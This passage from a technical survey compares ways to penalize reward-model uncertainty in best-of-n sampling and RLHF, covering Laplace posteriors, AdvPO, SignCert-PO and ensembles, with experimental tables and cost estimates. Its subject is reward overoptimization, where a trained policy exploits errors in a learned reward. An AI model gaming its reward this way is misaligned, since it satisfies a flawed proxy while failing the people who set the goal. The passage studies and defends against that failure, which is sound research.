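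The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model came from the OpenAssistant project. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500, harder maths | BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
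| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Subtracting the penalty reduced overoptimization on all three tasks. On the two harder tasks, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring the reward and choosing the most predictable answer worked even better.

Yu and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty on GSM8K, after scaling the rewards and penalties to have the same variance. Accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 72.5% at a strength of 0.2 and 81.0% at 0.8, then fell to 79.8% at 1.0. They label 1.0 as using the penalty alone, so the strengths appear to be mixing weights. If so, 0.2 corresponds to k = 0.25, and 0.8 to k = 4.

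For one problem, the answer with the highest reward among 1,000 candidates was wrong, long, and not in the required format. The variance penalty moved it down to 996th. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first.

Prediction error measures how unusual an answer looks, whereas Laplace variance also depends on which differences appear in the annotators' comparisons. Labelling more of the unusual answers would reduce the Laplace variance for similar answers, but it wouldn't directly reduce the prediction-error penalty. Running both penalties on the same maths problems and checking the selected answers against an answer key would show whether the comparison data improves selection.

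## Penalizing variance in reinforcement learning

Best-of-n with a variance penalty picks from answers already sampled from a fixed policy. In reinforcement learning, the penalty also changes which answers the policy generates later. Training favours answers with a high score and a low variance, so the policy can learn to exploit errors in the variance as well as the score.

### Where the variance enters a training step

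Two common training algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). With GRPO and a posterior over the reward head, one training step goes like this:

1. The policy writes n answers to a prompt.
2. The reward model computes the features z_j and score r_j of each answer.
3. The matrix H⁻¹, computed once from the training comparisons, gives the variance v_j = z_jᵀH⁻¹z_j.
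4. The penalty turns each score into r̃_j = r_j − kv_j, or r_j − k√v_j.
5. Subtracting the group's average r̃ from each r̃_j gives the answer's advantage.
6. The update raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

H⁻¹ stays the same for the whole run because policy training adds no new comparisons. A posterior over the adapters would also need a gradient for every answer in step 3, which means 256 gradients for 32 prompts with eight answers each. Ono and colleagues quickly ran out of memory when they used per-answer gradients for all of a reward model's weights, though adapter gradients are much smaller.

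PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each answer's score with that prediction instead of a group average. It applies the penalized score at the answer's last token.

PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO usually adds it to the loss, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The original GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This rescales the score and the variance penalty but not the KL penalty, because that penalty is in the loss. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the division doubles the advantages, which has roughly the same effect as halving the KL coefficient β. A variant called Dr.GRPO leaves out the division.

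### Setting k from the KL coefficient

Hahami and colleagues derive a value for k by imagining an adversary who makes each reward look worse. The adversary replaces an answer's reward distribution p with another distribution q, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between them. The worst case is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \min_q \big\{\mathbb{E}_q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

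If p is a Gaussian with variance v, the adversary's best choice is to keep the variance and lower the mean by v/β. The KL cost of this shift is v/(2β), so the net result is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{v(x,y)}{2\beta}$$

This is the variance rule with k = 1/(2β), so a KL coefficient of 0.05 gives k = 10. The formula also removes the earlier problem with units. If a developer multiplies the rewards and β by 10, the penalty also grows 10-fold, and the ideal policy stays the same.

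Substituting the penalized reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \frac{v(x,y)}{2\beta^2}\right)$$

At β = 0.05, the variance penalty divides an answer's odds by about 7 when the standard deviation is 0.1 and by about 66 million when it is 0.3.

Such a severe penalty depends on the Gaussian being accurate far into its tail. Answer A in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 0.44, and at β = 0.05 the adversary moves its mean down by 8.8 standard deviations. The training comparisons don't test the posterior that far out. The variance also has to be well calibrated. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning k freely may compensate for badly scaled variances, which a fixed 1/(2β) can't do.

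The derivation also uses β to scale two different penalties, one in the training objective for moving the policy away from the reference and one in the adversary's problem for distorting the reward distribution. Hahami and colleagues say that the two coefficients "need not coincide" and that they set them equal for simplicity. As a result, a developer who lowers β from 0.1 to 0.01 to let the policy move further also raises k from 5 to 50. Giving the adversary its own coefficient, say 1 instead of 0.05, would make k equal to 0.5.

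The posterior supplies the variance v, but subtracting it is a choice made to protect against the worst case. Hahami and colleagues show that averaging e^{r/β} over the posterior, instead of introducing an adversary, gives r + v/(2β), which rewards uncertainty. Maximizing the expected reward gives r with no correction. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test k = 1/(2β) in training.

### Uncertainty about the advantage

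With the variance rule and no division by the standard deviation, an answer's penalized advantage is

$$\tilde A_j = (r_j - \bar r) - k\,(v_j - \bar v)$$

where r̄ and v̄ are the group's averages. Any variance that all the answers share cancels, just as it does when the variance rule ranks best-of-n candidates. An answer whose variance is below the group's average gets a bonus, however, and a large k can make that bonus outweigh a poor score.

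What matters for the update is whether an answer is really better than the rest of its group, and v_j doesn't measure the uncertainty about that. With a posterior over the head, the unpenalized advantage is A_j = θᵀ(z_j − z̄), where z̄ is the group's average feature vector. This is linear in θ, so its distribution is Gaussian, with its mean at the usual advantage and variance

$$v^A_j = (z_j - \bar z)^\top H^{-1} (z_j - \bar z)$$

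The part of the Gaussian on the other side of zero gives the probability that the advantage has the wrong sign, as Ono and colleagues show:

$$p_j = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|A_j|}{\sqrt{v^A_j}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The chance that an advantage has the wrong sign is 2.3% if it is two standard deviations from zero and 31% if it is half a standard deviation from zero. For a posterior over the adapters, the same formula works with the gradients J_j in place of z_j.

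The four answers from the earlier two-feature example show how far the two kinds of uncertainty can differ. Suppose they form one group:

| Answer | Features | Score | Variance of score | Advantage, k = 0 | Chance of wrong sign | Advantage, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.19 | −1.13 | 34% | +8.46 |
| B | (0, 5) | 2.5 | 12.9 | −0.63 | 25% | −3.74 |
| C | (2, 5) | 4.5 | 13.1 | +1.38 | 7% | −1.93 |
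| D | (1, 5) | 3.5 | 12.9 | +0.38 | 34% | −2.79 |

Under the posterior, C has a 93% chance of being better than the group's average, and A has a 34% chance. With k = 1, the variance rule still lowers C's probability and raises A's. B, C and D all depend on feature 2, which is poorly tested, and the rule penalizes them for that uncertainty even though most of it cancels when they are compared with each other.

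Choosing A is defensible for a developer who mainly wants to avoid terrible answers, since B, C and D could all be much worse than they look. A developer who wants most updates to go in the right direction should use p_j instead. A simple way is to multiply each advantage by 1 − 2p_j, which would keep 87% of C's advantage but only 32% of A's and D's, and would never reverse an update.

Ono and colleagues derive a harsher rule, which moves each advantage towards zero by ε of its standard deviations:

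$$\tilde A_j = A_j\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon\,\sqrt{v^A_j}}{|A_j|}\right)$$

For answers with positive advantages, this subtracts the standard-deviation penalty from the advantage. It raises negative advantages instead, so an uncertain bad answer loses less probability. If the standard deviation is large enough, the advantage changes sign. With ε = 0.5, C's advantage falls to 0.92, while A's rises above zero, to 0.22, even though A is still more likely to be worse than average.

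### No direct test of a Laplace penalty

In the conclusion of the July 2024 version of their paper, Yang and colleagues state that the benefits of Laplace-LoRA extend to reinforcement learning, where it achieved the highest gold reward without a KL penalty. But the paper reports no such experiment. Its results section covers only best-of-n sampling, and its only reinforcement learning curves come from a policy trained without a variance penalty. The February 2024 version contains only best-of-n experiments and makes no claim about reinforcement learning results. The July claim may rest on an unreported experiment, but without settings or numbers it can't count as evidence.

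There also appears to be no later published test of a Laplace penalty in PPO or GRPO. Several papers have tried or proposed related methods:

- *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty proportional to √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), where Σ is computed from the features of answers by the supervised fine-tuned model. This has the same form as the last-layer standard deviation, but Σ describes which answers are common, not which differences annotators have judged.
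- *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* subtracts an uncertainty that depends on a moving window of recently scored answers. The same answer can therefore receive different penalties at different points in training.
- *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) converts each answer's prediction interval into a noise variance and uses it in GRPO. It holds out 20% of the training data to calibrate the reward model's intervals.
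- *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds the reward from sparse, non-negative factors, which it fits by variational inference, and reports less overoptimization.

### AdvPO

The closest test to a last-layer Laplace penalty comes from *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, in which Zhang, Ton and colleagues introduce a method called AdvPO. It measures uncertainty with the matrix

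$$M = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(z_i^+ z_i^{+\top} + z_i^- z_i^{-\top}\big)$$

The Laplace matrix H uses the difference between the two answers in each comparison, weighted by s(1 − s). M uses the answers separately and leaves out the weights. With gᵢ = zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻, as before, each comparison's contribution to M splits into

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, g_i g_i^\top + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_i^+ + z_i^-)(z_i^+ + z_i^-)^\top$$

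The first term is already larger than the Laplace contribution, because s(1 − s) is at most ¼. The second term counts whatever the two answers have in common as evidence, as Laplace-LoRA does when the code omits the cross terms. For the same λ, M never gives a larger variance than H.

AdvPO also applies the uncertainty differently. It looks for the single set of head weights that makes the policy as a whole look worst compared with some reference answers, such as human-written ones. The weights θ must stay within a distance b of the trained weights, as measured by M. Let ḡ be the average features of the policy's answers minus those of the reference answers. The policy's worst-case lead is then

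$$\hat\theta^\top \bar g - b\sqrt{\bar g^\top M^{-1} \bar g}$$

This is the standard-deviation rule with k = b, applied once to the policy's average instead of to every answer. During training, each answer gets the reward

$$r(x,y) - \frac{b\; z(x,y)^\top M^{-1}\bar g}{\sqrt{\bar g^\top M^{-1}\bar g}}$$

so an answer loses reward if its features point in the uncertain direction in which the policy has drifted, and gains reward if they point the other way.

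Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is never more pessimistic than penalizing each answer separately. For example, if half of the policy's answers lie 5 units above the reference answers on an untested feature and half lie 5 units below, a per-answer penalty lowers every answer's reward. AdvPO subtracts nothing, because an error in that feature's weight would raise one half's scores and lower the other half's by the same amount. If the policy started to favour one half, ḡ would no longer be zero and AdvPO would apply a penalty.

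Ono and colleagues object that using a single worst case penalizes reliable and unreliable answers equally. This overstates the problem, because the correction still depends on each answer's features, although it adjusts answers along only one direction at a time.

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the uncertainty tracks overoptimization. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies and reward models on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model, flipped 30% of the labels, and set β to zero. During PPO training, the uncertainty rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward. AdvPO reduced overoptimization, and its uncertainty stayed stable.

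They also tried a Gaussian process on the last-layer features, a Bayesian method conceptually closer to the Laplace approximation. It did about as well as M on assistant dialogues. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed. A penalty based on that uncertainty could have held back useful training.

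They then trained the reward models on human preferences and set β to 0.05. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' answers in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it contradicted itself or called a tie. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first method named in each row:

| Comparison | Assistant dialogues, 200 prompts | TL;DR, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
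| Per-answer penalty against PPO | 33.5, 39.5, 27.0 | 50, 20, 30 |
| Per-answer penalty against three-model ensemble penalty | 39.5, 29.5, 31.0 | 64, 8, 26 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0, 49.0, 20.0 | 75, 7, 18 |
| AdvPO against per-answer penalty | 36.0, 39.5, 24.5 | 67, 3, 30 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5, 39.5, 25.0 | 55, 6, 39 |

The first row comes closest to testing last-layer Laplace in reinforcement learning, because its method computes an uncertainty from M and subtracts it from each answer's reward. The results are mildly encouraging. The TL;DR result is fairly strong, but the 67 wins against 54 losses on the dialogues could easily be due to chance.

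Much of AdvPO's lead over PPO on TL;DR seems to come from the reference answers, since the margin shrank from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO used them too. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues took the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, but for AdvPO they also required that the uncertainty had stopped rising. Some of AdvPO's advantage may therefore come from using the uncertainty to choose the final checkpoint.

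### A comparison of five training methods

Ono and colleagues ran a broader comparison on TL;DR and on AlpacaFarm's instructions. Their method, SignCert-PO, uses the shrinking rule described above but replaces H with the identity matrix, so √(v^A_j) becomes the plain distance between an answer's features and the group's average. It therefore doesn't need the reward model's training comparisons. They set ε separately for each batch to reverse the updates for a chosen fraction of the answers.

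The other methods were plain Dr.GRPO, AdvPO, an ensemble of three reward models with a penalty proportional to their standard deviation, and behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO), which discourages answers that the original policy would be very unlikely to write. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer, as a percentage:

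| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Plain training | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
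| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

Several of the results for the larger models and AlpacaFarm come from a single run. AdvPO more than doubled the win rate of plain training with Pythia 1B, but did worse than plain training with Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR. The ensemble penalty did worse than plain training in all four TL;DR settings, and with Pythia 1B it left the policy worse than before reinforcement learning. That ensemble's members had only 410 million parameters each, but three 1-billion-parameter members gave about the same win rate, 5.9%.

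All these numbers are somewhat optimistic, because Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold-model win rate on the evaluation prompts. Those settings can greatly affect the win rate. With Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO's win rate rose from 20% to 60% when it reversed four tenths of the updates instead of one tenth. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR, the same change lowered the win rate from 66% to 60%. The ranking doesn't seem to depend on the judge, though, since an unrelated model, Gemma-3-27B, put the five methods in the same order for Pythia 1B.

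Plain training ended with a win rate of 21.0%, but it had peaked at 55.8% earlier in the run, above AdvPO's final result and not far below SignCert-PO's. Stopping at the peak would have recovered most of the benefit, although finding the peak requires a gold model or human judges. The KL penalty also mattered, because with β = 0.001 the gold reward collapsed under both plain training and SignCert-PO.

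It is also unclear how much of SignCert-PO's gain comes from measuring uncertainty. Ono and colleagues tested a version that ignores the distance between features and gives less weight to any answer whose score is close to the group's average. It reached 54.3%, a gain over plain training that is 85% as large as the full method's. They also describe a Laplace version, which puts H back in place of the identity matrix, but don't report testing it. That is the obvious next experiment, because it would show whether the comparison data adds anything.

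Collecting new labels may help about as much as adding a penalty. Retraining the reward model on the policy's current answers every 100,000 samples raised plain training to 57.6%, and combining this retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%. Each figure comes from a single run.

The average time per training step on eight GPUs was:

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 7.5 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
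| Ensemble penalty | 7.5 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| BSPO | 9.9 seconds | 13.4 seconds |
| AdvPO | 10.9 seconds | 16.3 seconds |
| SignCert-PO | 7.5 seconds | 10.8 seconds |

In Ono and colleagues' experiments, AdvPO took about 50% longer than plain training. They found no public code for it and wrote their own version, so some of the extra time may come from their implementation. With M⁻¹ computed in advance, the correction takes only a matrix-vector product and a dot product per answer. A last-layer Laplace penalty needs similarly little arithmetic, so it should add much less than 50% to training time.

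## What it costs and what it misses compared with an ensemble

An uncertainty estimate adds time to each training step. A developer also has to compute the estimate before policy training starts, set aside memory for it, and obtain the comparisons used to train the reward model.

### Costs for a 7-billion-parameter reward model

A reward model with roughly the dimensions of Llama-2-7B has 7 billion weights, 32 layers and d = 4,096 features. Rank-8 adapters on its query and value matrices contain 64 × 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) ≈ 4.2 million weights. The table compares five ways to get a variance from such a model. The memory figures are based on 16 bits per weight for full models and 32 bits for everything else.

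| Method | Training | Curvature pass over the comparisons | Stored besides one full model | Passes per scored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five full models | 5 full runs | None | 28 billion numbers, 56 GB | 5 forward |
| Five LoRA adapters on one base | 5 LoRA runs | None | 21 million, 84 MB | 5 forward |
| 20 small-network heads | 1 run, then 20 small fits on stored features | None | 11 million, 43 MB | 1 forward |
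| Last-layer Laplace | 1 run | Forward only | 17 million, 67 MB | 1 forward |
| Laplace-LoRA | 1 LoRA run | Forward and backward | 9.4 million, 38 MB | 1 forward, 1 backward |

The heads follow the design in *RewardUQ*, with two layers of 128 units each. The Laplace-LoRA row assumes q = 10 columns per large factor.

Last-layer Laplace stores the 4,096² entries of H⁻¹. Laplace-LoRA covers about a thousand times as many weights but takes less space, with 21 MB for the compressed factors and 17 MB for the adapters. Its factors would reach 67 MB at q = 32.

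Last-layer Laplace requires little matrix arithmetic compared with running the model. Summing the outer products for 62,000 comparisons takes about 10¹² multiplications, and inverting the sum takes roughly 7 × 10¹⁰. Scoring a single 500-token answer takes 3.5 × 10¹² multiplications, because every token passes through all 7 billion weights. Nearly all the computation in the curvature pass therefore comes from running the training answers through the network to get their features. Afterwards, computing zᵀH⁻¹z adds 17 million multiplications per answer, about 1/200,000 of the forward pass.

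Five LoRA adapters can share one copy of the base model in memory, but each needs its own forward pass because the adapters start in the first layer and the internal vectors differ from there on. LoRA does save memory during training, because the usual optimizer keeps two running averages for every trained weight. Yang and colleagues say that in full fine-tuning, this triples the memory needed to load the model. For 7 billion 16-bit weights, that means 42 GB instead of 14 GB.

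Laplace-LoRA needs only one forward pass, but also a gradient for each answer. A backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass when all the weights are trainable, and about the same amount when only the adapters are. One answer's adapter gradient takes 17 MB, so holding 256 of them at once takes 4.3 GB. Processing one small layer at a time reduces this to 34 MB.

Suppose a developer trains for one epoch on 62,000 comparisons and then scores a million answers. Counting in forward passes for one answer, the totals are:

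| Method | Training and curvature | Scoring | Total relative to one ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary LoRA reward model | 0.25 million | 1 million | 1.0 |
| Five full models | 1.86 million | 5 million | 5.5 |
| Five LoRA adapters | 1.24 million | 5 million | 5.0 |
| 20 heads, or last-layer Laplace | 0.37 million | 1 million | 1.1 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.50 million | 2 million | 2.0 |

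The differences in total running time are smaller in reinforcement learning, because each step also includes generating answers and training the policy on them. In the runs by Ono and colleagues, an ensemble of three small reward models added almost nothing to the time per step. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scoring takes a larger share of that time.

### The overhead measured for Laplace-LoRA

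Yang and colleagues timed Laplace-LoRA on their Llama-2-7B question-answering models. Each run trained an adapter for 10,000 steps and computed the Kronecker factors ten times during training.

| Question set | Time for LoRA alone | Time added by ten curvature passes | Memory without and with Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 8,287 s | 155 s (1.9%) | 8.34 GB, 8.43 GB |
| Winogrande, medium | 8,684 s | 155 s (1.8%) | 8.33 GB, 8.43 GB |
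| ARC-Challenge | 10,500 s | 641 s (6.1%) | 8.37 GB, 8.73 GB |
| ARC-Easy | 10,301 s | 641 s (6.2%) | 8.43 GB, 8.75 GB |
| OpenBookQA | 9,268 s | 1,258 s (13.6%) | 8.59 GB, 8.84 GB |
| BoolQ | 16,964 s | 672 s (4.0%) | 10.48 GB, 10.93 GB |

Yang and colleagues write that the extra time is about 10%, but the average of these rows is under 6%. They expect an overhead of around 1% in practice, because a developer needs only one curvature pass. On OpenBookQA, one pass would take about 126 seconds, while training four more adapters for an ensemble would take over ten hours.

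The added time matches to the second between the two Winogrande sets and between the two ARC sets, although the sets in each pair differ in size, so some of these figures may not be separate measurements. The memory totals are well below the 14 GB that 7 billion 16-bit weights occupy, so the frozen base must have been stored in a more compact format.

The 1% estimate also depends on long training. With four questions per step, each run processed 40,000 examples, which is more than 60 epochs over the 640 questions in the small Winogrande set. Reward models often train for a single epoch, as those in *RewardUQ* did. In that case, the curvature pass covers as much data as the training run and, by the arithmetic above, roughly doubles the training compute, though four more runs would still add far more.

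None of these timings include scoring. Laplace-LoRA computes gradients for every answer it scores, so that step is worth timing before using the method in reinforcement learning.

### Getting the training comparisons

Both Laplace methods need the reward model's original training comparisons, which publishers often keep private. Training more ensemble members requires the same data, so ensembles have no advantage here.

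A publisher could solve the problem by releasing H⁻¹ with the reward model. The file would be 67 MB, much smaller than the model, and would contain no annotators' text. It would have to match the released head and include the prior precision λ so that users could change λ later.

Compute time also grows with the size of the dataset. The Skywork base models in *RewardUQ* were trained on about 26 million comparisons. At 500 tokens per answer, extracting features for all of them with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 670 hours on one A100 GPU, assuming the GPU runs at roughly half its peak speed. Training five adapters on the same data would take ten times as long.

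Estimating H from a random 1% of the comparisons, with the data part multiplied by 100, would cut the 670 hours to about seven. The sample would still have 260,000 comparisons, which is plenty for 4,096 features. But it might miss rare kinds of comparison entirely, or count them a hundred times over.

### How noisy a five-member variance is

An ensemble estimates a variance from K scores. If the members' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance v, the sample variance s² has a relative standard error of

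$$\frac{\mathrm{SD}(s^2)}{v} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}}$$

If the members' scores are independent and normally distributed, a variance estimated from n members has a relative standard error of √(2/(n − 1)). This is 71% for five members, the figure Hahami and colleagues give. It falls to 53% for the eight adapters in *RewardUQ* and 32% for the 20 heads. Reaching 10% would take 201 members.

With five ensemble members, about 9% of answers get an estimated variance less than a quarter of the true one. Best-of-n makes this worse, because a penalty on the variance favours answers whose estimated variance happens to be low. If 16 candidates all have the same true variance and their errors are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one gets an estimate below a quarter of the true variance. With 20 members, the chance for a single answer falls below 0.1%.

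A Laplace variance has no sampling error, since it comes from a formula. A poorly chosen λ can still distort it by far more than 71%. But that error has the same sign and a similar size for many answers, so adjusting the penalty coefficient k can partly correct it. A similar adjustment can't correct the ensemble's random errors, because they differ from answer to answer.

An ensemble can also reveal the shape of a distribution. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten members, eight of which give a suspect answer a high reward while two give it a low one. They apply the adversary's formula, introduced earlier to set k, directly to the members' scores:

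$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i(x,y)/\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the eight high scores are 3 and the two low ones are −1. The mean is 2.2 and the sample variance s² is 2.84. At β = 0.5, the direct formula gives −0.20, and the Gaussian version, the mean minus s²/(2β), gives −0.64. At β = 0.1, the direct formula gives −0.84 and the Gaussian version gives −12.0. The direct formula cannot fall below the lowest member's score.

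A single Laplace posterior can't represent two camps like this, because it is always one symmetric bell curve. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles. The direct formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and five or ten members give little information about the shape of a distribution.

### One solution or several

The Laplace approximation only describes the weights near the solution that training found. Suppose two different solutions explain the comparisons equally well. One scores an answer at 2 and the other at −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. A Laplace posterior around the first solution gives 2 ± 0.3. Weighting both solutions equally gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.5.

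If each of five ensemble members is equally likely to end up at either of two solutions, the ensemble has a 94% chance of finding both. If only a tenth of training runs reach the second solution, all five members miss it 59% of the time.

This advantage depends on the members reaching solutions that really give different scores, not just different factorizations of the same adapter.

For linear heads on frozen features, the advantage disappears. With any positive weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, so every head trained to convergence on the same comparisons becomes the same head. *RewardUQ* avoids a similar collapse in its small-network heads by pulling each one towards its own random starting weights. A linear head shows what this does. If the starting weights have variance 1/λ and the data contribute a curvature of c in some direction, the variance across members is

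$$\frac{\lambda}{(c+\lambda)^2} \quad\text{compared with}\quad \frac{1}{c+\lambda} \;\text{ for Laplace}$$

The ensemble and Laplace variances agree where there are no data. With c = 25 and λ = 1, however, the ensemble's variance is 0.0015 and the Laplace variance is 0.038. The ensemble's variance omits the randomness in the annotators' choices, because all its members are trained on the same choices. Training each member on a different random resample of the comparisons adds about c/(c + λ)², and adding that term to the ensemble's variance gives exactly the Laplace variance.

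The members of a LoRA ensemble can reach different solutions, but they start very close together. Since B begins at zero, they all start with the features of the same pretrained model. They differ only in the random values of A and the head, and in the order of the training data. Their disagreement can rise early in reinforcement learning and then level off while answers keep getting worse.

A developer can push the adapters apart by rewarding a large nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of all the members' matrices placed side by side. For two rank-one matrices of length 1, this norm is 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if their outputs point in perpendicular directions. But the comparisons don't determine how strongly to push, so the size of the disagreement depends on a setting the developer chooses, much as the Laplace variance depends on λ.

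It is unclear how often separately trained reward models reach different peaks of the posterior. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, document inconsistent scores between reward models on many public datasets, and attribute the variability to small datasets and randomness in training. Their result shows that one training run isn't enough to trust a score, but models scattered around a single broad peak would disagree too. Raw scores can also differ because each model's zero point is arbitrary.

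To test whether one Laplace approximation could cover two ensemble members, a developer can average their weights and check the loss on held-out comparisons, which takes little compute. With LoRA, this means averaging the products BA, since the factors B and A aren't unique. If the averaged model predicts about as well as the two members, they probably lie in the same low-loss region, and a good local posterior might cover both. If the loss jumps, the members are separate solutions, and a Laplace approximation around one misses the other.

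### What the ensemble experiments found

In 2022, Gleave and Irving found only a weak link between disagreement among ensemble members and error. They suspected that the members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model. The next year, Coste and colleagues reported the large best-of-n gains described earlier.

When five-member ensembles were used in PPO without a KL penalty, subtracting the variance between members reduced overoptimization, but neither this nor using the lowest member's score eliminated it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimization with no notable loss of performance. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

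The gains held for reward models from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and for different amounts of training data. Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembling adds to the benefit of a larger reward model. This does not settle whether ensembling is the better use of a fixed budget. Five copies of their 44-million-parameter model have 220 million parameters in total, so the natural comparison is with a single model of that size.

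Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion, partly because they trained on human preferences for their dialogue and summary tasks, while Coste and colleagues took labels from a gold model. Human annotators have habits that every member of an ensemble can learn from their labels. Even with ensembles, summaries became too short when Eisenstein and colleagues optimized them for factual accuracy and too long when they optimized them for overall quality.

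Their most useful experiment for judging Laplace methods used the separately pretrained reward models described earlier, at three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they used one reward model to select the best of n answers, then scored that answer with the others. Models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model gave the answer higher scores than models from other runs did, even at the largest size. An ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model therefore leaves many overestimates uncorrected.

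A Laplace posterior has the same limitation, and so do ensembles that use less compute. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the LoRA ensembles and weight-averaging methods that followed their work varied only the fine-tuning.

Repeating the pretraining to cover this kind of uncertainty would be extremely expensive. Llama-2-7B was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 50,000 times as much arithmetic as the LoRA run in the cost example. A developer can get much of the same variety by building reward models on different companies' public base models, since those companies have already paid for the pretraining.

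Later work does not consistently favor ensembles. In *RewardUQ*, the last-layer posterior ranked highest in most settings, while computational demands limited LoRA ensembles to base models of 4 billion parameters, even on a machine with 378 GB of GPU memory. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2026) use Thompson sampling to learn which of several reward models to use for each prompt, updating the estimates as the policy changes. They report better results than both individual reward models and ensembles on instruction-following and reasoning benchmarks. Routing needs only the chosen model's score, so it avoids most of the scoring computation, but it doesn't estimate how uncertain that score is.

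### When each option is worth its price

For a large reward model, last-layer Laplace is a sensible first choice if the comparisons are available. It adds about 10% to the arithmetic in the example above. It makes the most sense on a base model already tuned for rewards, because the features are likely to capture what annotators care about. A set of small heads takes about as much compute and doesn't need a curvature matrix, but its variance estimate is noisier.

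Laplace-LoRA is worth twice the arithmetic only if its variance identifies bad answers that the last-layer variance misses. A developer can test this before committing to it by computing both variances for 2,000 heavily optimized answers, having people or a stronger model grade those answers, and checking which variance better predicts the errors. This takes very little work compared with scoring a million answers. Laplace-LoRA is better suited to best-of-16 than to reinforcement learning, because best-of-16 requires fewer gradients and has no training loop to slow down.

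Five LoRA adapters make sense when the reward model is small compared with the policy, so that scoring takes little of the total time, or when the only available base is a general-purpose model, because the adapters can adjust its features. Unlike Laplace, they can improve the average score as well as supply a variance. Five fully fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model are harder to justify because they need 56 GB of extra memory and still start from the same pretrained model.

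If a developer can run five forward passes per answer, it is probably better to use them on reward models built on several different base models. Each could have its own last-layer posterior with little extra compute, as in the Laplace-penalized ensemble described earlier, but the members would differ in more than their random seeds. The developer would need to put their scores on a common scale before combining them. If the annotators themselves favour long or flattering answers, all of these reward models would learn the same preference, so the money is better spent on new labels.
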